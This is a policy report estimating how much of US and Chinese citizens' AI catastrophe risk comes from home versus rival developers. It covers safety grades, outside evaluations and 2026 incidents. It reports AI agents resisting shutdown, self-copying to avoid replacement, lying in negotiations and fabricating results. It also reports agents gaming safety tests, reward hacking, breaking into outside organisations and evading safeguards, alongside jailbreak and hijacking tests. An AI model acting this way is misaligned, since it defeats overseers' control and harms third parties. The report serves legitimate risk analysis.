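# How much of a nation's AI catastrophe risk comes from its own developers and how much from a rival's

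## What does it mean to say that part of the risk comes from a nation's own developers?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that an advanced AI system causes an event that kills a large part of humanity. Companies in several countries build such systems, and the United States and China are the two main competitors. A citizen of either country therefore faces risk from her own country's developers and from the other country's. The size of each part matters a lot to a government deciding how much to spend on safety at home.

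The literature uses "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies it to several million deaths, or to severe disruption of the world's political order. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The higher threshold fits this question better, because an event of that size could not leave any large country unharmed, including the one where it began. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone alive is equally likely to die in it. The world population is under nine billion, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine, whether a company in California or one in Hangzhou built the system.

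Deaths would not fall so evenly, but the means by which such a disaster kills tend to cross borders. Covid-19 reached almost every community on earth. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could stay in the air for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that 5.5 billion people would starve after a nuclear war between America and Russia, though other researchers doubt that the effect would be so severe. Software can act abroad without being physically moved there, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, already operate across jurisdictions.

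### Three routes to a catastrophe

Developers can cause a catastrophe by losing control of a system, putting a dangerous tool within reach of people who misuse it, or building something that sets off a war between states.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for this. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The tendency can arise from ordinary training. Developers reward some outputs over others, and the goal the system picks up may differ from the one they had in mind. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a model trained to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay at the right-hand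 end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. That error is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a much more capable system would behave well in training and pursue its real goal only once people could no longer correct it.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The laboratory evidence is only suggestive. In one study, a model that had the chance copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (its trained parameters) to new servers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control into at least three degrees of severity. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. This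 report counts only the most severe cases as catastrophes.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm, and the standard example is using one to make a pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents, and Shulman and Thornley note that a lack of technology and expertise held it back. An AI system might supply that expertise. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons.

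The third route is conflict between states. *Dark Speculation* (2025) includes unauthorised control of advanced weapons, including nuclear arsenals, among its illustrative catastrophes. Commanders might also rely on machine recommendations because they are in a hurry, a danger Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or escalating a war are still lacking. This is the least developed of the routes. Conflict could also increase the risk from the first route. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that states at war may deploy poorly controlled systems, or give them dangerous powers, in conditions where people struggle to notice and correct a failure, though it treats this as its most speculative hypothesis.

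### Why the origin matters to a government that counts only its own citizens

Even if the deaths would be the same either way, a government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to ask where a catastrophe would begin, because the origin affects what it can do about the risk. It can pass laws that bind home developers (the organisations building advanced AI under its own jurisdiction), inspect them, and pay for their safety research. Such laws are being debated in the United States. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported at the end of November that the heads of the two companies had again called for tighter rules, citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards.

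Such laws do not reach rival developers, meaning those under a competing state's jurisdiction. A government can negotiate with the rival state, and it can withhold things its developers need, such as advanced chips. Negotiation is slow. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, and that the mechanism was still not working by mid-November. The two presidents then agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement is known from the American treasury secretary's account and does not appear in any written statement from the meeting.

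### Home risk, rival risk and the home share

Home risk, written a, is the chance that a system built by a nation's own developers causes a catastrophe within a stated period. Rival risk, written b, is the same chance for a rival nation's developers. The home share is the part of the total risk to the nation's citizens that comes from its own developers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10%, b is 20%, and failures on the two sides are independent, so a failure on one side doesn't change the chance of a failure on the other. There are four possible outcomes.

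| Outcome over the period | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only home developers cause a catastrophe | 10% × 80% = 8% |
| Only rival developers cause a catastrophe | 90% × 20% = 18% |
| Both would cause one | 10% × 20% = 2% |
| Neither does | 90% × 80% = 72% |

The total risk is 28%, not 30%, because simply adding a and b counts the 2% overlap twice. In general the total is a + b − ab. (Shulman and Thornley make the same correction when they combine risks of 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war and get 17%, not 18%.)

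These numbers are high. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate Shulman and Thornley use, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century, and the median machine-learning researcher in a survey they cite gave 5%. Larger numbers make the overlap easier to see. If a were 1% and b were 2%, the overlap would be 0.02 percentage points, which is hardly worth discussing.

At 10% and 20%, the overlap matters because the home share depends on who is assigned it. If the whole overlap is assigned to the rival, the home share is 8 out of 28, or 29%. If it is assigned to the home developers, the share is 10 out of 28, or 36%. An even split gives 9 out of 28, or 32%. No fact settles which is right, although timing may help. Two catastrophes of this size are very unlikely to happen one after the other, so "both" means that both sets of developers were on course to cause one and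 one of them did so first. Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If that holds, and if danger grows with capability, the Americans would often be first, which would be an argument for assigning the overlap to them and putting the home share at 36%.

If home developers became perfectly safe and nothing else changed, the total risk would fall from 28% to 20%. The rival would still have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, including in cases where the home developers would have caused one first. The drop of 8 percentage points is the avoidable risk. Under independence it equals a × (1 − b), where a is the home developers' chance of causing a catastrophe and b is the rival's. American safety policy can remove only those 8 points, so assigning home developers more of the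 blame is no reason to expect more from that policy. The rival's government can likewise remove 18 points by itself. The remaining 2 points disappear only if both sides become safe.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two risks are independent. Shulman and Thornley argue that plausible correlations between AI, pandemics and nuclear war would not reduce their total much, but those are three different hazards. American and Chinese developers build similar systems by similar methods, and sometimes from one another's models. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents sharing the same underlying model may fail in correlated ways. In the extreme case, which may be called nested failures, the rival's systems fail in every situation in which the home systems fail. The total in the example would then be just 20%, and the avoidable risk would be zero, even though home developers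 still had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Hard cases

It is often unclear whether a system counts as built by home developers, and such cases are becoming more common.

This report assigns risk according to who could have prevented the harm. A catastrophe counts toward home risk if home developers could have prevented it by building, guarding or releasing their own systems differently. Otherwise, if it comes from a rival's system, it counts toward rival risk. This rule suits a policy question because it follows what a government can require of the companies under its authority. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a somewhat similar legal argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, though they concede that no legal framework for this yet exists.

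Suppose a rival steals the weights of a home developer's model and runs it, perhaps with the safeguards removed, and the model causes a catastrophe. The rival is to blame, but the catastrophe counts toward home risk because better security at home would have prevented it.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. If a home developer releases such a model and somebody abroad removes its safeguards and uses it to cause harm, the developer could have prevented that harm by not publishing. But if an equally capable Chinese model was already free to download, withholding the American one would have prevented nothing. 80,000 Hours reports that most of China's AI companies release their best models openly, so holding back an American model might only delay the danger by about half a year. The rule therefore has to be applied to the harm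 that withholding the model would have averted, which may be much less than the harm done.

The most contested case is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It adds that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these firms and supports export controls against China. But in September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the same practice, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the six companies named in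 the advisory. China rejects the accusations.

The rival could certainly have prevented a catastrophe caused by a distilled model by adding safeguards of its own, but the American provider could also have reduced the risk. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts, and suggest that providers vary their responses or quietly send suspected operators to a weaker model. These measures have limits. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Whatever risk the provider's precautions would have removed is home risk, and the rest belongs to the rival, but nobody knows how large each share is. Distillation also happens in the other direction. Tom's Hardware reports a claim that the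 American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

Finally, a home company's system may be running in another country when it does the damage. The host government has some power over the system. Britain has been extending its corporate criminal law to conduct abroad, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts the same for crimes that AI agents commit or assist. Still, the company that built the system could have made it safer before deploying it anywhere, so this also counts as home risk.

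The rule covers only what home developers do with their own systems. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep pace without American help, especially chips. If the rule were read loosely, the United States "could have prevented" nearly any Chinese AI catastrophe by cutting off that help, and almost no risk would count as the rival's. Export controls fall outside the rule because a government imposes them on its rival.

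Other rules are defensible, and they give different answers. If a catastrophe is assigned to the country that built the system, only the distillation case is reassigned, and it goes entirely to the rival. If it is assigned to the country where the system was running, none of the four cases counts toward the home share. The choice of rule can make a large difference. If, in the example, 5 of the rival's 20 points come from distilled models that the rival could not have made had American providers guarded access better, the builder rule still gives an avoidable risk of 8 points and a home share of 32%, with the overlap split evenly. Under the prevention rule, perfect conduct by home developers would leave only the rival's other 15 points, so the avoidable risk is 13 points and the home share is about 49%. The total risk is 28% under both rules.

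## How careful are American and Chinese developers?

The chance that a country's developers cause a catastrophe depends on how capable their systems are and on how well the developers test and contain them. American systems are months ahead in capability. The evidence on which side is more careful is mixed. Outside experts who grade developers on safety rate the leading American companies well above the Chinese ones, but the AI agents known to have broken into other organisations' computers in 2026 all came from American companies.

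Those break-ins may mean that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones, that American agents are better at breaking into things, or that outsiders hear more about American failures.

### What developers publish

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A (4 points) to F (0), deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas, and omits the French company Mistral,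 which came last.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F |
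| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |

The five American companies average 1.8 and the three Chinese companies 0.7, a difference of about one letter grade. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large.

These grades mostly depend on what a company discloses. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell a company that is bad at safety from one that is bad at explaining what it does. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer. A company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't share the results would get much the same grade for risk assessment as one that tests nothing.

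The "current harms" column is less exposed to this problem because it is based partly on the models' safety benchmark scores and how well their safeguards resist attack. Z.ai and Alibaba do better there than Meta and xAI, so some of the gap between the countries is due to paperwork. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a chatbot gives harmful or untruthful answers, which has little to do with the risk of killing a large part of humanity. The column most relevant to that risk is "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems more capable than people. No company scored above a D+ in it, and all three Chinese companies failed, along with Meta and xAI.

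Much of the American lead comes from safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the steps it will take if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers that have published one. Nine are American, and the others come from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. None is Chinese, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

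In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already joined an international pledge at the Seoul AI summit that May, whose signatories each promised to publish a safety framework, but two years later it had not published one.

Four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had said they would pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped that promise, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place. An American company's safety framework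 still shows outsiders what the company tests for, but it has become a poor guide to whether the company would stop.

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results either. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found a safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were public by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

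The 3.6% figure sounds worse than it is because the researchers did not credit smaller versions of a model with a test of the main one, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would therefore score 10%. The researchers warned against ranking companies by these percentages, and against assuming that a company without published tests had run none. There is no comparable American count. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer has released a leading text model together with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. That finding does not depend on how versions are counted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for at least some of their major launches.

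The most systematic Chinese work on extreme risks comes from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk-management framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the framework to assess leading models in seven areas of risk and sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers newer models but does not assess biological weapons. Its five areas are cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

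This work shows that Chinese and American researchers take the same dangers seriously. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, China also set up a body in February 2025 that it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But the Shanghai researchers assess models, and their framework binds no company, so their work is little evidence of how carefully DeepSeek or Alibaba runs its own training.

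### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some of the tests used jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails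 and stole passwords.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A government's tests of its rival's products deserve some suspicion, but it's hard to see how political framing could turn a small difference into one between 94% and 8%. Better reasons for caution are that the models are more than a year old and that DeepSeek's are open-weight, which limits what any safeguard can do. DeepSeek's models also solved fewer tasks than the American ones on almost every benchmark in the same evaluation, so they could give an attacker less help even when they complied.

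In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The test therefore shows that K3's safeguards are weak, but it does not show whether the American ones work better.

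Independent Chinese tests of Chinese models are unusual. In the autumn of 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Fangcun found it safer than earlier DeepSeek models. However, when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It did so in 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said that the problems were common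 to large models.

Other experiments that gave American and Chinese models the same task support him. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 200 documents on Chinese AI agents for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, in The Straits Times, and found at least 20 studies of behaviour such as deception and resistance to control. In one study, researchers from several universities and a Chinese security company had agents bid for a simulated customer contract. Each agent had information about what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Models from Alibaba and Moonshot each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and a model from DeepSeek did so in 84%. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models produced similar results.

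In a second study, agents built on American and Chinese models had to work with broken tools and missing files. Both groups guessed, simulated results or invented files when they should have reported failure. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary factual mistakes because the agents had information showing the task had failed.

A third experiment comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where researchers reported in March 2025 that a system running on an Alibaba model had copied itself to another computing environment after finding out that it was about to be replaced. Nobody had instructed it to. The experiments also included American and French models, and no agent got onto the open internet.

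Safety tests have become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. Fangcun saw the same in DeepSeek's model and warned that the model might behave differently in normal use. A good result on a laboratory test is therefore weak evidence that a system from either country is safe.

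### What the law requires

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is stricter than any American rule in one respect, because the company needs approval before launch.

Chinese authorities mostly screen what chatbots say. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued test requirements that listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes how companies combine training in approved values with keyword filters so that their chatbots give answers acceptable to Beijing. Foreigners who download the weights don't get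 the filters, which are part of the Chinese service, so much of what the authorities check doesn't protect people abroad.

The registry is also a poor record of which models exist. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*, the many models from three of the best-known Chinese developers appear there as only three entries, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The 2023 rules also don't apply to systems that a company builds without offering them to the public, so they wouldn't cover an agent that escapes during training.

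The Chinese government has begun to address loss of control. In May 2026 it issued guidance that agents should stay within the limits their users authorise, and that agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and product recalls. In September a standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. It warns that models may acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities. SemiAnalysis points out that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to how capable a model is. The firm says China's binding rules govern applications and their effects on users.

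America has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety, and states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below a global catastrophe, but the definition covers the relevant dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and models that evade their developers' control. The largest companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

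SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk but leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. If Anthropic rewrites its framework to no longer require a pause, California can hold it only to the new version. The Chinese state checks models before release, but mostly for things other than catastrophic risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and adds little that anyone could enforce. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the heads of six technology companies had signed it with the president. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

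### The break-ins of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it, apparently to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The Straits Times mentions another OpenAI case in Australia and describes the nearest Chinese equivalents.

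| When (2026) | Developer | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Three models broke into three organisations; malicious software from one of them ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Disclosed in September | OpenAI | An agent breached a government health portal in Australia | The Australian government |
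| Reported in March | Researchers linked to Alibaba | An agent called ROME connected to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, until security systems stopped it | The researchers |
| Disclosed in September | DeepSeek | Agents in training forged user requests and got round safeguards | DeepSeek |

In the three American cases an agent got into somebody else's systems, while in the two Chinese cases the known damage stayed within the developer's own. The damage at DeepSeek was still quite serious. Colville adds in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the agents brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub, although DeepSeek had denied them access to it.

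The American cases show carelessness. Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April, and the company disclosed three break-ins at the end of July and a fourth case in September. OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough when 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. It identified them as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

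American developers are careless, but that doesn't mean they are more careless than Chinese developers. To compare them, we would need to know what Chinese AI agents did over the same months, and whether they could have done the same damage if they had tried.

Part of the American record reflects that American agents are good at hacking. Chinese agents would have found it harder. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the most capable American models managed it in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to between step 28 and step 29. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, made the same point in September when he told reporters that Chinese developers might need further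 advances before they met such cases.

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the real targets of 2026 were presumably better defended, but a Chinese agent could by then have broken into some network.

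Chinese agents also seem inclined to try. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, read the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and found that all the developers struggle with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot wrote that K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". In August an American company, Frontier Security, tested K3 in an environment whose settings mistakenly let it reach certain websites, and K3 immediately accessed GitHub.

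Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American AI-risk research non-profit, told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He did not think the Chinese examples were particularly dangerous currently, but expected agents to misbehave more competently as they become more capable.

### How much China's silence shows

The Reuters reporters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded shutdown. Colville found no Chinese technical paper reporting that an agent had harmed an outside organisation, and no outside evaluator who had shown that a Chinese agent did. These findings are less reassuring if such an incident could have happened without anyone hearing about it.

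Suppose Chinese developers had had three serious incidents, each with a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. An observer who had thought "no incidents" and "three incidents" equally likely should, after hearing nothing, think "no incidents" about twice as likely. If each incident had an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be under 1%, and the same observer should be almost certain that there had been no incidents. These numbers are invented, but the real chance that a serious Chinese incident becomes public is probably much closer to 20% than to 80%.

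One reason is the law. Under rules from 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, who need not tell the public. American companies have no general duty to disclose incidents publicly either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases. Chinese developers have less freedom to do so. Colville gives the example of Z.ai, which kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had identified. The list has disappeared from the company's website, and Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

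Chinese companies also face less pressure from outside and from their own staff. Many have no policy to protect whistleblowers, and Reuters notes that China has had nothing like the public warnings from American employees and executives. Scott Singer, who follows Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had a case like the Hugging Face attack, since "incidents might not be publicly reported".

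A victim outside China could report the harm publicly, as Hugging Face and the Australian government did. If a Chinese agent had done comparable damage to a foreign organisation, that organisation would probably have announced an attack. The lack of such reports about Chinese agents is therefore better evidence about harm abroad than about harm inside China. But a foreign victim might report an attack and never learn that a Chinese agent was behind it. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

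Open weights only partly make up for this secrecy. As Li of Fangcun argues, outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. But they can't learn from the weights how well a company isolates its test environments or whether anyone reads the logs. Those practices matter because the American break-ins happened during tests inside the companies.

### Danger at a given level of capability

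Deciding whether American or Chinese developers are more reckless requires comparing equally capable systems by how likely each is to cause a catastrophe in its developer's hands. Nobody has measured this danger per unit of capability, and the available evidence covers only parts of it.

The evidence on misuse suggests that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. In 2025 a common attack that the American models mostly resisted got past DeepSeek's safeguards, and in 2026 K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them. A Chinese model is therefore probably easier to misuse than an American one of the same capability, unless the American developer also publishes its weights.

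American and Chinese models appear similar in the behaviour that could lead to loss of control, though none of the experiments that included both matched the models for capability. An Alibaba team came closest to comparing the tendency behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave models from Alibaba, Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic a chance to leave their test environment to look for answers. Z.ai's model was the most inclined to try, and Alibaba's tried too. Alibaba has some interest in that ranking because it competes with Z.ai. The team did not record whether the attempts succeeded.

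The American record looks worst on containment, but there is almost no Chinese record to compare it with. Incident counts can't show which side contains its agents better unless we also know how many agents each side runs. If American companies ran ten times as many agents as Chinese companies under equally risky conditions, we would expect an average of 0.5 Chinese break-ins for every five American ones, so finding none would not be surprising. No developer in either country publishes the figures needed for this comparison.

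The more careful developer can still be the more dangerous one, because the danger depends on how capable its systems are as well as on how carefully it handles them. A company that takes twice the care with a system that could do ten times the damage is the greater threat, and the American companies have the more capable systems.

A proper comparison would test American and Chinese models of similar ability in the same environments, with all their safeguards on and without the models noticing that they were being tested. Testing the models this way is feasible, because the British and American institutes already test American models and anyone can download most of the Chinese ones. To compare containment, inspectors would need access to the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work there, and no Chinese developer is known to have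 made the same offer.

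## How large is the home share for the United States, for China and for everyone else?

Most of the world's advanced AI development happens in the United States, so most of the risk starts there too, unless Chinese developers are much more dangerous at a given level of capability. If American companies do about 80% of the most capable development and Chinese developers do the rest, the Chinese developers would have to be four times as dangerous to account for half of the risk.

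### Where the computing power is

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, so a country's share of those chips is a reasonable first guess at its share of AI development. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Counting only these two countries, the American share is 88%. An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, covered only large clusters of chips. In that count, the United States had about three-quarters and China 15%, which makes the American share of the two 83%.

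Smuggling could change these figures a little. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The middle estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Customs records may miss some of these chips, but even if there were 1.6 million and the records missed all of them, the United States would have about 81% of the two countries' total.

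A bigger problem is that these figures count every AI chip, whatever its owner does with it. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

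The five American companies were together using about 6.1 million AI chips. China's entire stock was then about 2 million, if 660,000 was a third of it. Even if China's leading developers had used all of those chips, the American companies would have had 75% of the two groups' combined total. The Chinese developers surely used fewer. If they used the same fraction of China's chips as the five American companies used of the world's, a little over a quarter, the American share would be 92%.

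A figure of 80% is therefore towards the low end of the plausible range. One reason to choose a low figure is that counting Chinese developers' chips understates what they can do with them. They work hard on making models run efficiently, and they can learn from existing American models.

The share may also change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States. Epoch AI is less optimistic about China's own chips and expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

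American policy could affect China's computing power more than Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is at least as powerful as an H100, so that sale would more than double China's stock of computing power from the end of 2025.

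### How far behind Chinese models are

Counting a country's chips shows how much AI it can build but not how good that AI is. To compare quality, Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As the online commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the method estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% on each test and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch then finds the capability level that best fits all of a model's results. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

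Every model that held the top score between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

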